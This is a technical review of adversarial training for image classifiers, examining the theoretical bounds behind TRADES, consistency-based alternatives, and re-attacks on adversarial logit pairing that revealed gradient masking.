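An input can count towards robust error in two ways. Either the model already gets the clean input wrong, or it gets the clean input right and some permitted copy lies across the decision boundary. No input can do both, so

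$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

where the boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. The same split works with more classes. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, has a natural error of 12.7% and, judging by its accuracy under twenty steps of PGD, a boundary error of at least 41.5%.

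Zhang and colleagues give an example in which reducing one part increases the other. The input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate over intervals of length $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, numbers from 0 to 0.1 have label $-1$, numbers from 0.1 to 0.2 have label $+1$, and so on. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, labels every interval correctly, so its natural error is 0. But no number is more than $\varepsilon$ away from a neighbouring interval, so an attacker can always cross a boundary, for instance by moving 0.13 to 0.09, and the robust error is 1. A classifier that always answers $+1$ is wrong half the time, but it has no boundary to cross, so its natural and robust errors are both 1/2.

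The example proves that the most accurate classifier need not be the most robust one. However, it relies on the attacker moving inputs to places where the correct label is different. The Bayes classifier correctly labels 0.09 as $-1$. This counts as an error only because robust error compares the prediction on the altered input with the original input's label. Image researchers generally assume that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class, so the example is not evidence about photographs.

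A very large penalty weight favours constant models, such as the classifier that always answers $+1$. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that, with $K$ classes, such a model's accuracy can be as low as $1/K$.

### The upper bound

Gradient descent cannot minimise an error rate directly, because the rate changes in jumps. Training instead uses a surrogate loss $\phi(f(X)Y)$, which is large when the score has the wrong sign. Two examples are the hinge loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \max(1-\alpha, 0)$, and the logistic loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$.

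The theorem requires a surrogate that is classification-calibrated. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a given input has the label $+1$. A score of $\alpha$ then has the average loss

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

The surrogate is calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than 1/2, excluding the scores that favour the more likely class strictly raises the lowest average loss. With the hinge loss and $\eta = 0.8$, the best score is 1, with an average loss of 0.4. The best score that is not positive is 0, with an average loss of 1, which is 0.6 higher.

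The function $\psi(\theta)$ is the largest convex function that stays below this gap as a function of $\theta = 2\eta - 1$. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a classifier's natural error exceeds the best possible by at most $\psi^{-1}$ of its excess surrogate loss. An excess hinge loss of 0.01 therefore limits the excess error to 0.01, compared with about 0.12 for the same excess logistic loss.

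Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues adds the boundary error. For any data distribution, any classifier $f$ and any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\!\left(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\right) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(X')f(X)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and the stars mark the lowest values that any classifier could reach. Calibration gives the first term on the right. The second term, which became the pair penalty, is at least as large as the boundary error, for the following reasons:

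1. The boundary error counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly. Counting every input near the boundary, right or wrong, can only increase the total.
2. An input is near the boundary when some permitted copy has a score of the opposite sign.
3. Two scores have opposite signs when their product is negative, and dividing the product by a positive $\lambda$ does not change its sign.
4. The surrogate is at least 1 for every negative argument, so its average is at least as large as the share of inputs near the boundary.

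The last step requires $\phi(0) \ge 1$, so the theorem assumes this and the logistic loss uses base-2 logarithms, which make its value at zero equal to 1. With natural logarithms, that value would be only 0.69. The first step makes the bound looser than necessary, because a misclassified input near the boundary contributes to both terms.

### Tightness and the MNIST check

Theorem 3.2 states that the bound is tight. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, there exist a distribution, a classifier and a value of $\lambda$ for which robust error exceeds the best natural error by exactly $\theta$ and the two sides of the bound are arbitrarily close. Proving a tighter bound of this form therefore requires further assumptions about the data or the classifier.

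The classifier in the proof gives every input a negative score. Suppose there are two possible inputs, each labelled $+1$ in 80% of cases, and the classifier gives both a score of $-0.01$. Its robust error is 0.8 and the best natural error is 0.2, so the left side of the bound is 0.6. Its average hinge loss is 1.006, which is 0.606 above the minimum of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the second term is zero, so the right side is 0.606. The bound is almost exact, but this classifier has no decision boundary, so all of its error is natural error. The proof therefore does not show how closely the penalty follows the boundary error of a neural network on images.

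Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on real data. They trained a small network to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, using the hinge loss and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and estimated both sides on the test set with 20 steps of PGD. An ordinary network made no mistakes on this task, so they took the best natural error to be zero. They report robust accuracy and the difference between the two sides, from which the bound follows by addition:

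| $\lambda$ | Robust error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57% | 1.24% |
| 3 | 0.59% | 1.18% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 0.66% | 1.25% |

They conclude that the bound is tight because it differs from the robust error by less than 0.7 percentage points. But the errors are just as small, and the bound is about twice the robust error in every row. For a CIFAR-10 network with a robust error of 54%, a bound twice as large would exceed 100% and be useless.

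### From the theorem to the training loss

The training loss differs from the bound in several ways, one of which is that Zhang and colleagues dropped $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and relied on $\lambda$ to compensate approximately. Dropping it changes nothing with the hinge loss. With the logistic loss, $\psi^{-1}(t)$ is close to $1.18\sqrt{t}$ for small $t$, so no constant multiple of the excess loss $t$ can match it. The multiplier would need to be about 12 at an excess loss of 0.01 and about 118 at 0.0001.

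The multi-class algorithm also divides the whole penalty by $\lambda$, whereas the theorem divides only the product of the scores inside the surrogate. The table below gives the logistic penalty for $\lambda = 1/6$, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 6.

| | Same decision, $f(X)f(X') = 1$ | Different decisions, $f(X)f(X') = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ inside the loss | 0.004 | 8.66 |
| $\lambda$ outside the loss | 2.71 | 11.37 |

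A pair with the same decision has almost no penalty when $\lambda$ is inside but still has a substantial one when $\lambda$ is outside. Training with $\lambda$ outside therefore continues to reduce the penalty on inputs whose decision no permitted change can flip. The theorem puts $\lambda$ inside, and its bound holds for every positive $\lambda$, whereas with $\lambda$ outside the bound is guaranteed only if the penalty weight is at least 1.

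The paper describes its extension to many classes as a heuristic. It replaces the product of scores with a multi-class loss between the two predictions, so the choice between cross-entropy and KL divergence matters again. Suppose a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 on the clean input and 0.49 and 0.51 on the adversarial copy. The decision has changed, so if the clean input was correctly classified, it adds 1 to the count behind the boundary error. The KL divergence is only about 0.0008, or 0.005 with a weight of 6. No fixed weight can make the KL penalty an upper bound on the boundary error, because both predictions can be arbitrarily close to even.

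In the same example, the cross-entropy in the paper's formula is 0.69. With two classes, it is never lower than that when the decisions differ, so any weight above about 1.44 gives an upper bound on the boundary error. The commonly used KL version does not bound the boundary error, whatever the weight. It may still be a good training loss, but only experiments can show that.

### The matching bound for plain adversarial training

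Plain adversarial training also minimises an upper bound on robust error, and the proof takes one step. If the model gets some permitted copy wrong, then $f(X')Y$ is zero or negative for that copy and the surrogate is at least 1. Therefore

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\!\left(f(X')Y\right)$$

This argument does not need calibration. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the bound, although elsewhere in the paper they object that defences of this type lack theoretical guarantees. They reply that the plain bound might not be tight in complex problems and may not capture the trade-off between natural and robust error.

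The first part of the reply is possible but unproven, since Theorem 3.2 compares TRADES with other bounds of its own form and not with the plain loss. Either bound can be the smaller one. Take two inputs with the label $+1$, the hinge loss, $\lambda = 1$ and a minimum surrogate loss of zero:

| | Clean score 2, lowest permitted score 0.5 | Clean score 0.5, lowest permitted score −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
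| Actual robust error | 0 | 1 |
| Plain adversarial loss | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bound behind TRADES | 0 | 1.75 |

The bound behind TRADES is tighter than the plain adversarial training loss on inputs whose predicted label no attack can change, and looser on the rest. Which is tighter on average depends on the model and the data.

The second part of the reply is right that the plain loss has a single term, while TRADES has separate terms for accuracy and stability whose relative weight a user can change. But this supports only having an adjustable weight, and mixed adversarial training can also have one, on its clean and adversarial label losses.

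### Comparison with the best achievable robust error

The left side of Theorem 3.1 is also a problem because it compares robust error with the best possible *natural* error. In the alternating-interval example, the best natural error is 0 and the best robust error is 1/2, so the left side can never fall below 1/2. A classifier that minimises the right side need not have the lowest robust error. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues make a similar criticism in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They add that the theorem covers only two classes and unrestricted classifiers, whereas real training chooses among the networks of one architecture.

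They work with a stricter standard called $\mathcal{H}$-consistency, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models that training can choose from. A surrogate loss is $\mathcal{H}$-consistent if driving it down to its lowest value within $\mathcal{H}$ also drives the robust error down to its lowest value within $\mathcal{H}$. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound makes this quantitative:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(h) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{rob}}(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; g\!\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{surrogate}}(h) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{surrogate}}(\mathcal{H})\right)$$

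for every model $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and some non-decreasing function $g$. In general the bound has extra terms, called minimizability gaps, which measure how far the best single model in $\mathcal{H}$ falls short of choosing the best model separately for each input. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, stresses that such bounds also apply to models that are only approximately optimal, which is the situation after any real training run.

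Both methods fail by this standard. Mohri, Zhong and colleagues (2021) had shown that worst-case versions of convex losses, the type that plain adversarial training uses, lack a closely related property for important sets of models. Awasthi and colleagues then constructed a problem for linear classifiers in which some classifier has zero robust error, but minimising the TRADES loss does not lead to it for any value of $\lambda$, whether $\lambda$ is inside or outside the surrogate. These counterexamples give no reason to prefer either method. They rule out a general guarantee, but because they use specially chosen data, they do not show how often the failure occurs in practice.

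### A different pair penalty from consistency theory

Awasthi and colleagues propose a replacement, the smooth adversarial loss. Its derivation starts from a plain adversarial loss. Let $m$ be the clean margin, meaning the score multiplied by the label, and let $m'$ be the lowest margin among the permitted copies. If the function $\Phi$ never changes by more than $\nu$ per unit of margin, then

$$\Phi(m') = \Phi(m) + \left[\Phi(m') - \Phi(m)\right] \;\le\; \Phi(m) + \nu\,|m - m'|$$

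The right side is the smooth adversarial loss. It is the sum of a label loss on the clean input and a pair penalty that grows with the distance between the clean and adversarial outputs. With many classes, the penalty measures the distance between two lists of margins, each containing the true class's score minus each other class's score. If the clean and adversarial logits differ only by the same constant for every class, this penalty is zero, but ALP's is not. As in TRADES, the training attack tries to maximise the penalty.

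The theoretical guarantee, however, comes from a plain adversarial loss with no pair penalty. Awasthi and colleagues first prove an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound for this loss, replacing the usual convex surrogate with one that never exceeds 1 for each rival class and falls to zero once the margin is large enough. The smooth loss, which is easier to optimise, is an upper bound on the plain loss, so a weaker guarantee holds for it too. That weaker bound still subtracts the minimum of the plain loss, so minimising the smooth loss perfectly may not bring the right side to zero.

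Both guarantees also depend on the minimizability gaps, which vanish when some model in $\mathcal{H}$ has zero robust error and the surrogate meets a further condition. Awasthi and colleagues consider zero robust error realistic because a network can reach 100% adversarial accuracy when trained on the training and test data together. This shows the network can fit a finite dataset, which is a weaker result than zero robust error on the distribution the data came from.

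In their experiments, they compared their algorithm, PSAL, with TRADES using the same architectures, $\varepsilon = 8/255$, early stopping and averaged weights. Each figure is a mean over three runs, with the TRADES result first:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | 40 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% → 86.07% | 55.92% → 57.12% | 55.19% → 55.66% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% → 86.63% | 57.90% → 59.01% | 57.05% → 57.46% |
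| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% → 62.25% | 31.39% → 34.11% | 29.93% → 30.63% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% → 94.31% | 61.01% → 63.12% | 57.84% → 58.08% |

Clean accuracy improves consistently, by 1.3 to 1.7 points. The gains in robust accuracy depend heavily on the attack: they are 1.1 to 2.7 points under PGD, but only 0.2 to 0.7 under AutoAttack. On SVHN, the gain falls from 2.1 points to 0.24, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Much of the apparent advantage under PGD arose because PGD was a weaker attack against the new model than against TRADES.

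*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extended the approach to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, its version beat TRADES by at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack. The lead was 1.12 points in robust accuracy and 2.54 in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, and 0.29 and 0.95 on SVHN. The research groups behind the two papers overlap, so this is not an independent replication. Neither paper retrained a plain adversarial baseline in the same set-up, so the experiments compare one pair penalty with another and do not measure what a pair penalty adds to plain adversarial training.

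### Whether the two predictions should agree

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy may come from requiring a model to give the same probabilities for every permitted altered copy of an input. We can reasonably assume that a small change leaves the true class the same, but the probability of that class may not stay the same. For example, blurring a cat's only visible ear can make the picture more ambiguous even though it still shows a cat.

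Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for the clean picture and 0.7 for an altered copy, and a model predicts both exactly. The TRADES penalty for this pair is 0.116, even though no model could be more accurate. Plain adversarial training with the true probabilities as its target would also penalise the altered prediction, because it compares 0.7 with the clean picture's 0.9. A model can reduce either loss by making its predictions for the two pictures differ less than the data justify, so the objection applies to both methods.

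Pang and colleagues propose to compare the prediction at each altered input with the true probabilities *at that input*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x') \,\Vert\, p_\theta(y \mid x')\right)\right]$$

This error, which they call SCORE, is zero for a model that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training points, a small network trained on SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained on the usual robust loss did not. The example used the true probabilities, which nobody has for photographs. Pang and colleagues also accept that some trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains in practice when data is limited.

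To get round the missing probabilities, they replace the KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, for which the usual robust loss and SCORE differ by at most a constant. The same device gives the most direct theoretical comparison between TRADES and plain adversarial training. For any such distance and any penalty weight $\beta \ge 1$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{plain}}(\theta) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{TRADES}}(\theta;\beta) \;\le\; (1+2\beta)\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{plain}}(\theta)$$

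The first inequality holds because the distance from the adversarial prediction to the truth is at most the distance from the clean prediction to the truth plus the distance between the two predictions. The second holds because the distance between the two predictions is at most twice the worst distance from the truth. If one loss reaches zero, so does the other. With a weight of 6, however, the TRADES loss may be anywhere from 1 to 13 times the plain loss, so the two methods can select different models. TRADES normally uses the KL divergence, which does not obey the triangle inequality, so the result does not cover its usual form.

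Distances that obey it trained poorly. On CIFAR-10, the sum of absolute differences reached at most 47.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 53.0% for the KL divergence. Pang and colleagues therefore used the squared error, for which they prove a looser version of the bound on SCORE, and retrained both TRADES and plain adversarial training with ResNet-18, averaging over five runs. With the KL divergence, TRADES was 0.75 points ahead of plain adversarial training under AutoAttack and one point behind in clean accuracy. With the squared error, its robust lead shrank to 0.03 points (49.44% against 49.41%), and it was 1.4 points ahead in clean accuracy. The squared-error runs also used a different learning rate and a different rule for choosing the final model, so the loss may not account for the whole change.

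## Re-attacked models: what remained of the gains from adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, two research groups attacked networks trained with adversarial logit pairing (ALP) much harder than its inventors had. Two networks the inventors released turned out to have almost no robustness. In networks that one of the groups trained itself, the penalty still gave a small gain over mixed adversarial training, but none over plain adversarial training.

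### The original results

Kannan and colleagues compared ALP with mixed adversarial training on three datasets. The last two columns give robust accuracy under white-box attack:

| Dataset and network | Test attack | Mixed training | ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | $\varepsilon$ = 76.5/255, 40 steps of 2.55/255 | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| SVHN, RevNet-9 | $\varepsilon$ = 12/255, 10 steps of 3/255 | 44.4% | 46.9% |
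| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | Targeted, $\varepsilon$ up to 16/255, at most 10 steps of up to 2/255 | 3.9% | 27.9% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed on the two smaller datasets, rising from 98.5% to 98.8% on MNIST and falling from 96.9% to 96.2% on SVHN. On ImageNet the ALP network had a clean accuracy of 72%, which Kannan and colleagues describe as a slight dip. Under attacks transferred from other models, ALP was more accurate than plain adversarial training by 1.5 percentage points on MNIST, 0.8 on SVHN and 10.2 on ImageNet.

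The abstract of the adversarial logit pairing paper presents the ImageNet result as an improvement from 1.5% to 27.9%. The 1.5% comes from an earlier defence by Kurakin and colleagues, while the paper's own mixed-training baseline reached 3.9%. Adding the penalty therefore gained 24.0 points.

Both the ImageNet baseline and the attack look weak in hindsight. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under ten iterations of PGD, using adversarially trained networks with added filtering layers. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ, but it suggests that the baseline's 3.9% was far below what adversarial training could achieve on ImageNet.

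Ten attack steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255. The permitted range is 32/255 wide, 16/255 on either side of the clean value, so an attack that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. The MNIST attack has the same limitation because it can move each value by at most 102/255 in a range 153/255 wide.

Kannan and colleagues also tried a KL penalty like the one in virtual adversarial training. On MNIST it beat the baseline but did consistently worse than ALP, whichever order they put the two predictions in. They presumably measured this with the same PGD attack, so the result is weak evidence for preferring squared logit distances. They did warn that nobody had proved that their networks' true robustness was close to the measured figure, and that stronger attacks might follow.

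### The attack on the released ImageNet model

Within the year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reported stronger attacks in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). They attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had published with their code. According to the code page *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, it was a ResNet-v2-50 for images of 64 by 64 pixels. They first ran the published evaluation code, where raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged.

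When the attack used $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and a random target class for each image, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and 98.6% as the target class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images for the ALP model and an ordinary network. They varied each image in two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random choice of plus or minus for each pixel value. Around some images, the ALP model had a bumpier surface, with a dip in the loss close to the clean input. Gradient steps make slow progress on such a surface, and PGD did need more steps against the ALP model than against the ordinary one. With enough steps, it reduced the accuracy of both to roughly zero at 16/255.

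Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result in private correspondence, but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The 27.9% is indeed for an InceptionV3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a ResNet. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that the attacked model's cross-entropy loss used only clean images. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend ALP on top of mixed training, which also applies that loss to adversarial images.

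The re-attack shows that the released model's true accuracy under the targeted attack is at most 0.6%. This bound does not apply to the unreleased InceptionV3 model, but the result makes that model's 27.9% accuracy hard to trust. That figure came from a ten-step attack, and the released model had also looked robust until the attack used more steps. The re-attack also does not measure the effect of the penalty, because Engstrom and colleagues compared the ALP model with an ordinary network, not an adversarially trained one.

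Mosbach and colleagues attacked a second released model, which Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The model's training also combined the ALP penalty with label loss on clean images only. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under ten steps of PGD to 3.6% under the strongest attack.

### Networks retrained with and without the penalty

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks with and without ALP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, keeping the architecture, number of epochs and training attack budget the same within each dataset. They then searched a grid of step sizes and step counts for effective PGD settings, repeated the attack from many random starting points and took the worst result for each image.

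On MNIST, with $\varepsilon$ = 76.5/255, the strongest attack used 200 steps of size 50/255 and 10,000 restarts. On the other two datasets, with $\varepsilon$ = 16/255, it used 400 steps of size 4/255 and 100 restarts. On Tiny ImageNet, attacks targeted the least likely class during training and a random class during testing. Each test used 1,000 randomly drawn images. Each table cell gives the result without ALP, then with it. "Default PGD" means the usual setting of one restart, with 40 small steps on MNIST and ten on the other datasets.

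| Dataset and baseline | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mixed training | 99.1% → 98.3% | 95.6% → 97.2% | 88.2% → 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, mixed training | 73.8% → 70.4% | 18.6% → 21.8% | 7.3% → 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, mixed training | 46.3% → 45.2% | 25.1% → 26.3% | 9.4% → 13.5% |
| MNIST, plain adversarial training | 98.9% → 98.4% | 95.2% → 96.6% | 88.0% → 85.7% |
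| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 65.7% → 65.7% | 16.0% → 19.0% | 6.7% → 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, plain adversarial training | 41.2% → 37.0% | 25.5% → 25.4% | 16.3% → 16.5% |

ALP stayed ahead of mixed training under the strongest attack on all three datasets, and its lead on Tiny ImageNet grew from 1.2 points to 4.1. ALP led plain adversarial training by 1.4 points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10 under default PGD, but trailed it by 2.3 and 0.3 points under the strongest attack.

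The restarts caused the reversal. In a single run of 200 large steps on MNIST, the adversarially trained network with ALP was still 1.1 points more accurate than the one without it (93.8% against 92.7%). The 10,000 restarts then lowered accuracy by 8.1 points with ALP and by only 4.7 points without it. Testing both networks with the same default attack would have shown a gain from ALP.

One plausible reason for the difference between the two baselines is that half of the label loss in mixed training comes from clean images. The penalty shifts some of the emphasis back to adversarial inputs, which are the only inputs plain adversarial training uses. On Tiny ImageNet, dropping the clean images from mixed training raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points, while adding ALP raised it by 4.1. Dropping the clean images also lowered clean accuracy more, by 5.1 points compared with 1.1 for ALP.

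This explanation does not fit all the results, however. Mixed training with ALP also had higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training on MNIST, by 1.9 points, and on CIFAR-10, by 3.8 points, but it was 2.8 points behind on Tiny ImageNet. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also 4.7 points higher. The choice between the recommended form of ALP and plain adversarial training therefore depends on the dataset.

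The baseline also affected the original MNIST result. Mosbach and colleagues used the same architecture and default attack as Kannan and colleagues, but their mixed-training network scored 95.6% instead of 93.2%. ALP improved on that score by 1.6 points, half the original gain of 3.2. The gain appears to have shrunk because the baseline was better trained, since the ALP score itself was slightly higher than in the original paper.

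Mosbach and colleagues also tested the penalty with label loss on clean images only, which is closer in form to TRADES. Under the strongest attack, this version scored 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, about the same as ALP with mixed training, but only 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet. The results on the smaller datasets show that a network can become robust, by this measure, without label loss on adversarial inputs. The Tiny ImageNet result is consistent with those for the two released models, which were trained with the same kind of loss.

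### Targeted attacks during training

Engstrom and colleagues had also objected that, on ImageNet, ALP trains against targeted attacks, which depart from the min-max formulation and may miss errors that are easier to produce than the targeted one. They argue that the advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet applies to evaluation, not training.

The appendix to the paper by Mosbach and colleagues contains a direct test. These are their Tiny ImageNet results for mixed training, under the strongest attack with random targets:

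| Training attack | Clean accuracy without → with ALP | Robust accuracy without → with ALP |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted at the least likely class | 46.3% → 45.2% | 9.4% → 13.5% |
| Untargeted | 54.7% → 37.4% | 17.9% → 20.1% |

Without a pair penalty, switching to untargeted attacks in training raised robust accuracy by 8.5 points and clean accuracy by 8.4 points. Adding ALP after the switch raised robust accuracy by another 2.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 17.3 points, which few users would accept. A poor training attack in the baseline can therefore make a pair penalty look more useful than it is.

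The comparison also depends on which class the test attack targets. When Mosbach and colleagues targeted the least likely class instead of a random one, the network trained with ALP had a robust accuracy of 19.7%, compared with 21.8% for plain adversarial training with targeted attacks. The same two networks had been almost equally robust against random targets.

### Sampling error and the size of the perturbations

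With only 1,000 test images, differences of one or two points can arise by chance. An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 1.0 point for an accuracy of 88% and 0.8 points for one of 7%. The standard error of a difference between two networks is larger, because both measurements contribute. Applied to the main table, this gives:

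| Dataset | Change from ALP, mixed training | Change from ALP, plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +1.7 (standard error 1.4) | −2.3 (1.5) |
| CIFAR-10 | +3.2 (1.3) | −0.3 (1.1) |
| Tiny ImageNet | +4.1 (1.4) | +0.2 (1.7) |

The gains over mixed training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are more than twice their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of images. The MNIST gain could easily be noise, and so could all three changes relative to plain adversarial training. The standard errors are calculated as if the two samples were independent, and the true errors are probably somewhat smaller if both networks were tested on the same images. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. Only one network was trained per setting, and a different random seed might change the scores by a point or more.

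Another problem with the CIFAR-10 result is that Mosbach and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 16/255, twice the usual value, and no network reached 11% accuracy under the strongest attack. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a model that predicts "cat" for every image has a robust accuracy of 10% at any $\varepsilon$. The improvement from 7.3% to 10.5% therefore raised the network's accuracy from slightly below that of a constant prediction to about the same level. This is little evidence of how ALP would perform at 8/255, where adversarially trained networks still classify around half of the test images correctly under attack.

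### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two standalone defences that need little computation because they don't use adversarial inputs during training. Clean logit pairing randomly pairs clean images, and logit squeezing directly penalises logit size. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for mixed adversarial training. On SVHN, clean logit pairing reached 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for mixed adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues hoped that such methods would make models robust with almost no extra computation.

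Because no such models were public, Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, and found that their robustness disappeared almost completely:

| Dataset | Clean logit pairing, default PGD → strongest attack | Logit squeezing, default PGD → strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.4% → 4.1% | 70.6% → 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8% → 0.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.2% → 0.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |

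To see why so many restarts were necessary, they recorded the loss that PGD reached from 10,000 starting points around individual MNIST images. A loss above $-\ln(0.1) \approx 2.3$ guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine must have more. For some images, only a small share of the starting points led to a loss that high, so a single restart would usually miss the error.

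Switching to an attack that does not use the model's gradients did not solve the problem by itself. After one run of SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, the logit squeezing model still had 54.1% accuracy on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used their code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, to invite others to find attacks that need less computation to break these models.

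*Square Attack* (2019) introduced the random-search attack that later became part of AutoAttack, and tested it on the same models with a single run of up to 20,000 queries. On MNIST, it reduced the accuracy of clean logit pairing to 6.1% and that of logit squeezing to 2.6%, lower than PGD had managed with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, it reduced them to 0.2% and 7.2%, respectively. These results are strong evidence of gradient masking.

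*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) still defends logit squeezing as a possible replacement for adversarial training. To check for masking, it runs PGD with very large perturbations on a CIFAR-10 model, and accuracy falls to 14.48% at an $\varepsilon$ of 50 on the 0–255 scale and to 2.07% at 100. This shows that the attack does not fail completely, but PGD could still miss many errors at 8 or 16, where the claims of robustness apply.

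These failures also cast doubt on what remained of ALP's gain. Its penalty acts on the logits too, and Mosbach and colleagues found local maxima in the loss surfaces of some ALP networks. On MNIST, the surface around some images had a maximum at the clean input, so small steps in any direction would lower the loss. They could not say whether the gain over mixed training was real robustness or whether PGD just had a harder loss surface to search. More restarts might reduce the gain further, but no number of them would prove that it is real.

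### Later tests of ALP

Some later papers retrained ALP models but did not test them against attacks this strong. *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) tested ALP on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The lowest accuracy was 94.5% for ALP and 95.4% for TRADES. Both are well above the 85.7% to 89.9% that Mosbach and colleagues' ALP networks kept under 10,000 restarts, probably because the 2020 paper's attacks were weaker.

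*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) finds that ALP makes a model more robust but clearly reduces its clean accuracy. It attributes the drop to forcing the logits of clean and adversarial inputs to be close, which it considers unreasonable because the inputs come from different distributions. It proposes a penalty on the relative sizes of the logits instead.

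AutoAttack is a better check because it includes the attack that had exposed the weakness of the logit methods that need less computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind TRADES, used it in *PRBench* on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. Their ALP loss has no label loss on clean inputs, so it should be compared with plain adversarial training. They also trained a version with label loss only on clean inputs, which they call clean logit pairing, but its formula compares each image with its own adversarial copy, so it is a form of ALP.

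| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.83% | 49.46% | 46.34% |
| Adversarial label loss with pair penalty | 73.98% | 54.08% | 48.41% |
| Clean label loss with pair penalty | 81.47% | 53.34% | 49.05% |

Under PGD, ALP was 4.6 points ahead of plain adversarial training, but under AutoAttack its lead fell to 2.1 points. It also lost 9.9 points of clean accuracy. The version with clean label loss gained 2.7 points under AutoAttack and lost only 2.4 points of clean accuracy. If these figures come from all 10,000 test images, the standard error of each difference is about 0.7 points, so both gains under AutoAttack are probably not just due to the choice of images.

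*PRBench* is unclear about the exact penalty. Its formula applies the penalty to probabilities, but its text describes the method as logit pairing. The code may well use logits, because the squared distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, and it would be surprising if so small a term, with a weight of 1, lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points.

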